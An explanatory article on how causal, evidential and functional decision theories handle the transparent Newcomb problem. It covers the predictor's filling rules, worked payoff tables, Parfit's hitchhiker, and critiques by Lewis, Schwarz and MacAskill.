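# Causal decision theory in the transparent Newcomb problem

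## What is the transparent Newcomb problem, and why does causal decision theory find the big box empty?

The transparent Newcomb problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. An agent faces two glass boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent can see which. The agent may take only box B (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied the agent and put the million in box B only if it expected the agent to one-box.

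Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the boxes, so an agent that follows CDT takes both, whatever it sees. The predictor can work that out in advance, so such an agent almost always finds box B empty and gets $1,000, while agents who would have left the $1,000 get a million. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect in CDT or a misfortune that can happen to people who reason correctly.

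### The original problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In this first version, box B is opaque. Nozick described the problem again in 1974 for readers of *Scientific American*, in a piece that Martin Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A Being that has predicted many people's choices correctly puts $1,000,000 in box B if it expects the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the person to take both. It also leaves box B empty if it expects the person to choose at random, for example by tossing a coin. The person knows all of this and chooses after the Being has finished.

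| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Nozick gave an argument for each choice. The dominance argument compares the payoffs in each column of the table. Box B is already full or already empty, and in either case taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The expected-utility argument is that, because the Being is reliable, people who take both boxes almost certainly get $1,000 and people who take only box B almost certainly get $1,000,000. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) calculates the expected payoffs for a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Taking both boxes is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, and taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

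The predictor can be far less accurate than that. Many of Nozick's correspondents calculated that, on these sums, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking only box B and 37 favoured taking both. The rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

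Each argument has a general theory behind it. According to *Preface to this edition* (Cambridge University Press, 2016), most philosophers in 1969 already knew the theory behind the expected-utility argument from Richard Jeffrey's work, and Nozick presented his problem as a conflict between that theory and the principle of dominance. Jeffrey's theory is now called evidential decision theory. CDT, which supports the dominance argument, came later. Under both theories, an agent should maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, but the theories differ over which probabilities to use.

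Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything already observed. Write *x* for what the agent has observed, *o* for a possible outcome and U(*o*) for its value. Then the value of an act *a* is

EDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *x*, *a*) × U(*o*)

The probability here is an ordinary conditional one: how likely the outcome is, given that the agent does *a*. CDT replaces it with the probability of the outcome if the agent were to intervene and bring *a* about:

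CDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *x*, do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) takes the "do" operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To evaluate do(*a*), the agent sets its act to *a* in its model of the world, updates whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else as it was. If the act and some other fact are correlated only because they share a cause, setting the act doesn't change the other fact.

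Nozick's 1974 piece describes a man who knows that one of two people is his father, but not which. One of them carried a dominant gene for a painful disease that kills people in their middle thirties, and the same gene gives its carriers a taste for scholarly life. The man would somewhat prefer to be an academic, but he reasons that choosing graduate school would be a sign that he has the gene, so he becomes a professional baseball player. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, because the man's career is evidence about who his father is but has no influence on it. Causal decision theorists treat the prediction in Newcomb's problem the same way, as a settled fact that the act gives evidence about but cannot change.

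The formulas give opposite answers to the opaque problem. For EDT, the probability that box B is full is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so the values are the $990,000 and $11,000 above. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the first value as $999,000 at one point in their worked example but give the right figure elsewhere.) A CDT agent uses the same probability, *p*, that box B is full for both acts, since neither act causes the box to be full. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*.

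A CDT agent that knows how it reasons, and knows that the predictor knows this too, will set *p* at about 0.01. It then values one-boxing at $10,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, so it takes both boxes, expecting the larger one to be empty. Nozick stressed this in reply to readers who thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the Being. He wrote that someone who accepts the dominance argument "does believe he will end up with only $1,000" and still thinks it best to take both.

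### Making box B transparent

In the same piece, Nozick came close to the transparent problem, in which the agent can see what is in box B before choosing. He imagined that the far side of box B is glass and that someone else has been staring into it for a week before the choice. He did not think this made it a significantly different decision problem, but it makes the dominance argument vivid, because the onlooker can see that the contents are fixed and that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, whatever the contents are.

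Allan Gibbard and William Harper described such a case in their 1978 paper, an early statement of CDT. Greene (2018) quotes it from a 1981 reprint in *Success-First Decision Theories*. In Gibbard and Harper's case, the subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and only then decides whether to take the thousand dollars as well. Greene also warns that several philosophers, including Derek Parfit, use "transparency" in this connection to mean that others can predict the agent, not that the agent can see into the boxes.

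Most later writers use the version from *Good and Real*, a 2006 book by the computer scientist Gary Drescher, which his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* summarizes. The predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the world and runs a simulation in which the agent sees a million dollars in the larger box. The predictor then puts a million dollars in the real box if the simulated agent takes only the larger box, and leaves it empty if the simulated agent takes both. Drescher holds that an agent who sees the million should take only the larger box, and concedes that this is "shockingly counter-intuitive". Yudkowsky and Soares agree with him but acknowledge that the more common view is that one should take both.

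### How CDT arrives at the empty box

Suppose the agent sees that box B is full. The agent now gives probability 1 to the million being there, and neither act can change that. Taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking only box B brings $1,000,000, so a CDT agent takes both. Suppose instead that box B is empty. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 and taking only box B brings nothing, so the agent again takes both. A *policy* specifies what the agent will do if it sees box B full and what it will do if it sees box B empty. The CDT agent's policy is to take both boxes in either case.

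The predictor can reach the same result from the outside. It does not need a brain scan or a simulation. It is enough to know that the agent follows CDT and can do the subtraction. Expecting the agent to take both boxes if it saw a million, the predictor leaves box B empty. With an accuracy of 99%, it makes the opposite forecast one time in a hundred, fills the box by mistake, and the agent walks off with everything. Before it enters the room, then, the CDT agent can expect

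0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

About nine-tenths of that figure comes from the predictor's rare mistakes. In the other 99 cases the agent gets $1,000.

A CDT agent also two-boxes in the opaque problem, with the same expected payoff of $11,000. In the earlier formula, two-boxing beats one-boxing by $1,000 whatever the probability *p* that box B is full. Looking into the box only moves *p* to 1 or 0, so it doesn't change the agent's choice.

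Greene adapts a version without boxes from the philosopher James Joyce. On Monday, a rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. Last Friday, the psychologist deposited $1,000,000 in your account if and only if they predicted that you would refuse the bill. To make the problem transparent, Greene has the psychologist also tell you whether the deposit went through. If it did, you can have the million with or without the bill, and if it didn't, you can have the bill or nothing. Refusing the bill therefore looks pointless, and CDT's answer is appealing mostly because this is such an ordinary thought.

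The calculation assumes, as the standard problem does, that the agent is sure of being the real chooser. If the predictor works by simulation, the agent might wonder whether it is the simulated copy, whose choice causes the box to be full or empty. Dawn Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, argues that this uncertainty can lead even a CDT agent to one-box.

### What transparency does to EDT

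Unlike CDT agents, EDT agents act differently in the transparent problem than in the opaque one. In the opaque problem, an EDT agent leaves the $1,000 because doing so is strong evidence that box B is full. Once the agent can see that box B is full, the probability that it is full is 1 whichever act the agent goes on to perform, so the EDT values are $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one. EDT agents therefore two-box on seeing the million, unless, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, they were already certain that they would one-box, since nobody can condition on an act to which they give probability zero. The predictor foresees the two-boxing and leaves box B empty, as it does for CDT agents.

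This matters because the favourite argument against CDT in the opaque case is that one-boxers end up rich, so if two-boxers are so clever, why aren't they rich too? Evidential decision theorists have often made this argument. But Greene observes that when the boxes are transparent, agents who follow either theory tend to end up poor, and a follower of some third theory could make the same argument against both. An argument from wealth therefore cannot, on its own, support EDT. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, presents the case as a counterexample to the idea that CDT and EDT take opposite sides in such problems, with EDT's followers always ending up richer. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, does recommend one-boxing in both versions.

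### What exactly does the predictor predict?

In the opaque problem, the predictor only has to find out what the agent does when it cannot see into box B. Drescher notes in his talk that the opacity keeps the agent from learning the result of the simulation, so the simulation does not have to predict its own outcome in order to predict the agent. Glass boxes remove this protection, because what the agent sees depends on the prediction and may in turn affect what the agent does.

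When the agent can see into box B, the predictor cannot always follow the obvious rule, "fill box B if and only if the agent will in fact one-box". Consider an agent that two-boxes on seeing box B full and one-boxes on seeing it empty. If the predictor fills the box, the agent takes both, so the box should have been empty. If the predictor leaves it empty, the agent takes only that box, so it should have been full. More computing power would not help, because both options violate the rule. Arbital points this out, and Dawn Drescher's post calls such an agent a "rebel".

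The same post calls the reverse agent a "conformist". It one-boxes on seeing box B full and two-boxes on seeing it empty. For this agent, the obvious rule is too weak to settle the outcome. If the predictor fills the box, the agent one-boxes, and if the predictor leaves it empty, the agent two-boxes, so the prediction is correct either way. Whether the agent leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000 depends on some further, unspecified fact about the predictor.

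The remedy is to let the predictor act on what the agent *would* do on seeing a given thing, whether or not the agent ends up seeing it. There are three natural ways to do this:

- Full-box rule: the predictor fills box B if and only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full.
- Empty-box rule: the predictor fills box B if and only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it empty.
- Either-way rule: the predictor fills box B if and only if it expects the agent to one-box whichever it sees.

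Every policy now has a definite result. With a predictor that makes no mistakes, the four possible policies earn the following amounts.

| Policy | "Will in fact one-box" | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Either-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box (CDT) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box on full, two-box on empty (conformist) | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
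| Two-box on full, one-box on empty (rebel) | Impossible | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |

Drescher, Arbital, and Yudkowsky and Soares all use the full-box rule. Drescher explains it in response to the worry about conformists. The predictor must predict what the agent would do if it saw the million or, if the agent is a computer program, what its source code would return given the million as input. If an agent, such as the conformist, would one-box on seeing box B full, the predictor makes a mistake by leaving it empty, even though the agent then properly takes both boxes.

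The predictor can examine the agent's response to more than one sight. Drescher makes this point by citing a dual-simulation variant from *Good and Real*. The predictor does need a definite instruction for every combination of answers, as in the either-way rule. Dawn Drescher suggests another way to deal with agents whose choice depends on what they see, which is to add a third arrangement in which both boxes are empty and present it to both conformists and rebels.

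The rule determines what an agent must be willing to do to get the million. Under the full-box rule, it must be willing to leave the $1,000 when it sees $1,000,000 in the big box. Under the empty-box rule, it must be willing to leave the $1,000 and take an empty box, which is much stranger. The highest earner under this rule is the rebel, who would take only the big box if it were empty, and so finds it full and takes both. A CDT agent meets neither condition, because it decides after looking, when taking both boxes always gets it an extra $1,000. It gets $1,000 under all three rules in the table, or $11,000 on average if the predictor wrongly fills the box one time in a hundred.

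### Why the predictor is allowed to make mistakes

Some statements of the problem, including the online forum post *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, use a perfect predictor. This simplifies the arithmetic, but it means a CDT agent never sees a full box B, so the question of what it should do on seeing one is about a situation that cannot arise for it. The difficulty is worse for an EDT agent, because calculating the value of two-boxing in front of a full box requires conditioning on a combination of events with probability zero, which leaves its formula undefined.

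Arbital therefore stipulates that the predictor has been right in a couple of dozen games but not in a thousand, or that it is right 99% of the time but not 99.9%. An agent that sees the million and considers taking both boxes can then suppose that the predictor has made its first mistake. Otherwise the agent might doubt what it sees, and the puzzle would become one about perception. *Good and Real* also has a version with a fallible predictor, which follows the full-box rule with probability 99% and reverses it with probability 1%, filling the box for exactly those agents who would take both. A CDT agent therefore finds the big box full 1% of the time and leaves with $1,001,000.

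Under the full-box rule, one can check a prediction only when box B is full, because only then does the agent face the choice that the predictor was forecasting. Arbital describes a hypothetical history in which everyone who saw a full box B one-boxed, while some who saw an empty one protested that they would have one-boxed if it had been full. Nobody can test that claim directly, but the predictor's accuracy in the testable cases is evidence that these people are wrong about themselves.

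## Why do functional and logical decision theory leave the visible thousand behind?

An agent that sees the million in box B and takes only that box gives up $1,000 for something that is already there. Gary Drescher's defence of this starts by explaining what choosing is. In his 2009 talk, he imagines a computer program that simulates a small world and fixes everything that happens in it. An agent in this world has some fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out what would happen if it moved each way, and it moves right. Drescher holds that choosing is a computation of this kind, which selects an act according to how desirable its result would be. The computation takes place even though its outcome was inevitable, just as someone can add up a list of numbers whose total was inevitable.

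The agent never moves left, so its reasoning about the cliff concerns something that does not happen. Drescher calls the relation this reasoning relies on the "would be-if" or subjunctive relation, and argues that it can hold between an act and something the act does not cause. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and say that a state of the universe has property P if the laws of physics lead from it to Drescher's right hand being raised a billion years later. If he would like the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, he need only raise his hand now. Doing so doesn't change or influence the past, but that past state would have had P if he were to raise his hand and lacked it if he were to lower his hand. Leaving the hand down because the past is fixed would be a mistake, since in a deterministic universe the position of the hand is fixed too.

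Newcomb's predictor attaches money to a property like P, namely whether its snapshot of the world leads, by physical law, to the agent taking only the larger box on seeing a million. If an agent that sees the million were to take both boxes, the snapshot would have been different and the box would have been empty. Drescher grants that this contradicts what the agent sees, but he does not count that as an objection, because choosing always involves asking what would be true if one did something one will not in fact do. The forum post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* calls these relations "subjunctive acausal means-end links" and reports Drescher's view that people tend to call actions "ethical" when they take such links into account.

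The hand example leaves it unclear which past facts vary with the act. Nozick's baseball player could argue that if he chose graduate school, the past would have been one that led him there, perhaps with a father who carried the gene. *Good and Real* (2009), a review of Drescher's book on the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts one-boxing but not this explanation of it. The reviewer cannot see why the subjunctive relation should count as more than a correlation unless it is equivalent to causation, and prefers to say that one-boxing causes the money to be in the box. Drescher said in the talk that he had no precise theory of the relation and hoped that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others would supply one.

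### Two calculators

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever something runs it or accurately predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too, because the same sum fixes both displays. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two things when the same computation fixes the behaviour of both, whether or not one causes the other.

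Two calculators in Paris and Tokyo might also both happen to be pink, but that is only a correlation. If the Parisian owner had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Subjunctive dependence does not require a shared history. If humans and aliens had invented arithmetic separately, their calculators would still agree.

A predictor that models the agent is like a second calculator, because it works out what the agent's procedure will return. A gene doesn't do this, so the baseball player has no reason to avoid graduate school. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about an imaginary lesion that causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An FDT agent smokes in that case and one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. An imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it, just as a faulty calculator still gives some evidence of what a working one would display.

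The authors also use the comparison against the dominance argument. They argue that comparing the two acts while holding the prediction fixed is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 while 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. If one instead holds the link between act and prediction fixed, two-boxing no longer dominates. In their view, every theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot be a neutral test between them.

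### What an observation does

In the opaque problem, an FDT agent reasons much as an EDT agent does and reaches the same sums, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The two theories come apart when the agent can see into box B. Where CDT uses P(*o* | *x*, do(*a*)), FDT uses the probability of the outcome if the agent's procedure were to give a certain output:

FDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)) × U(*o*)

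FDT(*x*) stands for the output that the agent's procedure gives on observing *x*. CDT's formula conditions on the observation, so once the agent has seen a full box, every scenario it considers contains a full box. FDT's formula uses the observation only to determine which output the agent sets. The agent sets FDT(full) if it sees a full box and FDT(empty) if it sees an empty one. In both cases, it weighs the possible outcomes with the probabilities it had before it looked.

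Take the full-box rule and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Suppose that FDT(full) is to one-box. With probability 0.99, the predictor foresees this and fills box B, and the agent takes the million. With probability 0.01, the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, and then FDT(empty) controls what the agent does. Under this rule the prediction does not depend on FDT(empty), so the agent may as well take both boxes in that case and collect $1,000. The value of one-boxing is

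0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

If FDT(full) is instead to two-box, the agent has the same prospects as a CDT agent, worth $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint $10,010, the part of this figure that comes from the predictor's mistakes, as "$110,00".) The agent therefore leaves the $1,000, even though it can see the million. When it considers two-boxing, it imagines a scenario in which it would probably have seen an empty box, and it likes that scenario less. It still believes that the box in front of it is full and that two-boxing would not empty it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which help the agent choose but are not beliefs about the world.

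The predictor does not have to be nearly this good. Let *r* be the probability that it is right. When it is right, an agent that one-boxes on a full box gets $1,000,000 where a two-boxer gets $1,000, a gain of $999,000. When it is wrong, the first agent gets $1,000 and the two-boxer gets $1,001,000, a loss of $1,000,000. The two policies are equally good when

*r* × $999,000 = (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000,

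which gives *r* = 1000/1999, or about 50.03%. This is slightly lower than the 50.05% in the opaque problem, because an agent that can see an empty box can at least take the $1,000 beside it.

### Four policies under three rules

The next table, an original calculation, extends these sums to the other filling rules. It assumes that the predictor does the opposite of what the rule requires 1% of the time.

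| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Either-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | **$990,000** |
| Always two-box (CDT) | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| One-box on full, two-box on empty (conformist) | **$990,010** | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Two-box on full, one-box on empty (rebel) | $10,010 | **$990,990** | $10,010 |

An FDT agent that chooses a whole policy picks the one with the highest figure in each column. Under the full-box rule, it leaves the $1,000 when box B is full and takes it when box B is empty, so it never gets nothing. Under the empty-box rule, it takes both boxes when box B is full, since the predictor's decision does not depend on that response. It must also be willing to leave the $1,000 and take only box B when that box is empty, which many people find absurd, and it has to do so one time in a hundred. Under the either-way rule, it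 must one-box in both cases. FDT therefore recommends taking only an empty box under the last two rules, but not under the full-box rule, which most defenders of one-boxing have in mind.

The either-way rule also creates a difficulty for an agent that chooses one response at a time, as in the formula above. Suppose the agent expects to two-box whatever it sees, which gives it an expected payoff of $11,000. Changing only its response to a full box lowers that to $10,990, and changing only its response to an empty box lowers it to $10,010. Neither change is worthwhile alone, although making both would raise the expected payoff to $990,000. An agent that compares whole policies would make both. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer that version of FDT but set it aside, because as far as they can tell the difference matters only in problems with several agents. Here it matters with one agent and a predictor,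 though only if the agent is very sure how it will respond. Changing the response to a full box becomes worthwhile once the agent gives more than one chance in 98,000 to one-boxing on an empty box.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Giving up $1,000 seems less strange in a story that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the traveller will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Death would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. Should the traveller pay once they are in the city?

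CDT and EDT both advise against paying, because the traveller is already safe and gains nothing more by paying. A traveller who knows they follow either theory cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay once safe, so it usually gets the lift.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as the transparent problem under the full-box rule. The driver gives the lift if they expect the traveller to pay on reaching the city, and the predictor fills box B if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing that box full. The payoffs also match if the traveller loses $1,000 by paying, nothing by being rescued and not paying, and the equivalent of $1,000,000 by dying. Adding $1,001,000 to each outcome gives $1,000,000, $1,001,000 and $1,000, the payoffs for one-boxing on full, two-boxing on full and two-boxing on empty. According to Arbital,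 no known decision theory rejects the similarity. The empty-box rule would correspond to a much odder driver, who rescues only people who would pay $1,000 after being left in the desert.

Many people nevertheless want to pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this is because the vivid image is death in one story and cash in the other, and because failing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That is fair, but it applies to both intuitions. Someone confident about taking both boxes can use the equivalence between the two problems to argue that a purely selfish traveller should not pay, and that our reluctance to say so comes from morality.

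### Information and wealth

Yudkowsky and Soares give other arguments that do not rely on the desert, including one based on what CDT and EDT agents would commit to in advance. Another concerns the value of information. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An EDT agent can expect $990,000 when box B is opaque but only $11,000 when it is transparent, so it would pay for a blindfold. An FDT agent would not, because under the full-box rule, being able to see raises its average payoff by $10, from $990,000 to $990,010. This is a good argument against EDT but not against CDT, whose followers expect $11,000 with or without the blindfold.

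The argument from utility applies to both theories, since FDT agents almost always see a full box and leave rich. Yudkowsky and Soares think the other arguments get their force from this one. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, since she would get more of what she wants from life. If CDT were the correct theory, a loving parent might have reason to hide the decision theory textbooks. The comparison is between kinds of agent before the predictor has acted. Among agents who already see a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more, so a causal decision theorist can accept every figure and still deny that the figures determine what an agent should do after seeing the full box.

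### Timeless and updateless theories

Logical decision theory is Arbital's name for the family of theories that treat a choice as the output of a computation. The family includes FDT and two older theories that reach one-boxing by different routes. Timeless decision theory, in the form that Arbital considers first, updates on what the agent sees. The agent accepts that box B is full, then uses a causal model that includes its own algorithm. In that model, if the algorithm had returned "take both boxes", the box would have been empty. Arbital notes that this form of the theory gets the highest score on this problem, but not on every problem of this class.

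Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that one should follow the policy that looks best given one's beliefs before any observation. A UDT agent therefore ignores the sight of the million when evaluating policies. The policy with the highest expected payoff includes taking only box B when it is full, so the agent does that. FDT's formula is closer to this approach, since it uses the observation only to find the right output to set.

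Arbital also describes a trick, noticed by Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota, for agents who have until the end of the day to choose. When the agent finds itself in the problem, it resolves to one-box if and only if the S&P 500 closes higher that day. If box B is full, the predictor must expect the index to rise, and the agent can buy options that pay off when it does. The forecast could easily be worth more than the million. An empty box is harder to use because it shows what the agent would have done after seeing a full one. The agent must therefore be confident that its own trades do not move the index and that it would have made the same resolution whether the box was full or empty.

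### Supposing that a computation gives a different output

If an FDT agent one-boxes on seeing a full box, it is a mathematical fact that its procedure returns that answer for that input. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to suppose that the procedure returns something else, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Philosophers call this a counterpossible supposition. There is no accepted account of what would follow from one, which Yudkowsky and Soares call the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

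The paper's formula avoids the problem by assuming that the agent already has a graph of what would change if its output changed. Judea Pearl worked out how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and the paper calls this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In the standard story the right graph seems obvious, especially if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, but that judgement comes from whoever describes the problem, not from the theory.

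They also consider avoiding the difficulty by having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision procedure. This fails because the predictor is forecasting the agent's actual procedure. For the prediction to change as well, the agent must imagine a predictor that treats the actual procedure as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition. In defence, they argue that people manage such reasoning in practice. Mathematicians, for example, can think about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison is of limited help because those mathematicians do not know whether the conjecture is false, whereas an FDT agent may be almost certain that it one-boxes and still has to imagine otherwise.

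In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published objections from his referee report on an earlier version of the paper. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, then supposing that FDT recommended two-boxing would imply both that box B is empty and that it contains a million. Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent, since the agent presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out. Incoherence would undermine Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected-utility reasoning from simpler conditions on preference and belief, also applies to FDT, because the theorem requires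 coherence.

Schwarz also worries about whether FDT, if it gave a different answer to one problem, would still give the same answers to others. If not, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. A small version of this question arises in the transparent problem. The sums above assume that the agent can imagine changing either FDT(full) or FDT(empty) and leaving the other alone. Under the full-box rule this assumption matters little, because one-boxing on a full box wins whatever the response to an empty one. Under the either-way rule, it can make the difference between $11,000 and $990,000.

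Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general charge that FDT relies on impossible scenarios by replying that CDT does too, since it has the agent imagine a different act while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, saying that a causal decision theorist who considers one-boxing imagines an ordinary scenario in which the agent's decision function outputs one-boxing. He also asks why an FDT agent could not suppose that it is the kind of agent who one-boxes in this problem. Such agents are possible, even if they do not follow FDT, so the supposition would not contradict any mathematics.

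## Is it irrational to leave money that one can see?

Causal decision theorists say it is irrational to leave money that one can see. They use the dominance argument, which holds that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B, whether box B is full or empty. Seeing the contents does not change that.

A defender of this view still has to explain why two-boxers end up poor. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that two-boxers had not turned down a fortune: "When we made our choices, there were no millions to be had." In the transparent problem, a typical CDT agent can see this because one box is empty. Lewis quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. He preferred to say "pre-rewarded", since the irrational choice does not cause the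 reward.

Some philosophers with causalist sympathies find this too easy. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that causal decision theorists should do more than dismiss the problem as one in which people are "paid to be irrational".

### Lewis's standoff

Lewis did not think that the moral settled the argument, and he asked whether one-boxers also had to accept it. If a good predictor could make rational people poor whatever rationality is, then on any view, wealth would not prove that a choice was rational. He concluded that the one-boxers he had in mind, who followed EDT, could consistently reject the moral.

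Lewis imagines a predictor who announces that it will leave the million for people it expects to make whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. By that standard, one-boxing is rational if it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, the ratio of $1,000 to $1,000,000. If the increase is smaller, one-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards it, which makes the increase close to 1. If the increase is larger, two-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards that instead, and one-boxing makes the million less likely. An increase of exactly 0.001 also leads to a contradiction. Nobody can carry out the announcement, because a convincing promise to reward a choice makes that choice rational by EDT's standard. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep its own view of what the riches prove about rationality.

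Lewis's proof does not carry over to transparent boxes. It assumes that the chooser remains convinced, while choosing, that the prediction was correct, so that the act is evidence about what is in the box. An agent that can see a million learns nothing more about the contents from its own act. By EDT's standard, one-boxing is therefore irrational, yet the predictor rewards those it expects to one-box. EDT's followers can foresee this before they look, so they need Gibbard and Harper's moral as much as causal decision theorists do. FDT's followers do not need it, because a version of Lewis's proof works for them. By FDT's standard, a large enough reward for being predicted to give a certain output is a reason to give it.

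### Two ways to compare the winnings

Suppose that 100 agents who always two-box and 100 who always one-box face a predictor that is right 99 times in 100.

| | See box B full | Each gets | See box B empty | Each gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always two-box | 1 agent | $1,001,000 | 99 agents | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Always one-box | 99 agents | $1,000,000 | 1 agent | $0 | $990,000 |

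Two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead of one-boxers who see the same thing, but across all agents they are $979,000 behind on average. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, and which comparison to trust depends on what determines the subgroups. If doctors group patients by how ill they were before taking a drug, they should compare patients within each group. But if the drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who end up with the same blood pressure would hide its benefit. Comparing winnings cannot settle which case the transparent Newcomb problem resembles. Causal decision theorists treat the contents of box B like the earlier illness, which the choice cannot affect, while proponents of FDT treat them more like the blood pressure, because the prediction varies with the agent's choice.

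Greene describes the disagreement as being about what an experiment should vary. If it varies the act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If it varies the agent's decision theory and lets the predictor respond, agents whose theories recommend one-boxing earn far more. Both experiments measure causal effects, since the theory an agent follows helps to cause the prediction. Greene favours the second because it would be odd if more rational agents did worse than less rational ones with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck.

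In a 2019 exchange with a reader, Schwarz accepted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average than purely selfish CDT agents. But he thought it better to compare the theories' results in many different problems, ignoring how the agent came to face them. CDT generally wins by that test, because it doesn't count in FDT's favor that FDT agents usually see a full box. Schwarz admitted that he could not prove his test was better.

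In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the answer also depends on what one knows when one asks. Yudkowsky and Soares had appealed to what a parent would want for a beloved daughter. MacAskill replies that if he knew what was in the boxes and she did not, he would hope that she followed CDT. On this view, a parent who can see that box B is full should hope that she takes both boxes, even if the same parent hoped for the opposite before the predictor acted. MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares have confused the question of which decision procedure is best to have with the question of which acts are right. An agent may do better by being disposed to leave the $1,000, even if leaving it is not the right act.

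### Does the predictor play fair?

Any decision theory can look good in a game rigged in its favor. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", on which an agent chooses whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could enrich agents who follow this theory and punish everyone else, but that would be no reason to adopt it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's predictor is like this. It responds to the act it expects, whatever reasoning leads to that act, so it "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". Greene agrees that the predictor is not rewarding irrationality as such. He thinks those who judge acts by their causal effects should accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

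Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit that they have not defined fairness precisely. Their example is a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The game punishes players only for how they act, but that agent always loses, while followers of other theories may win.

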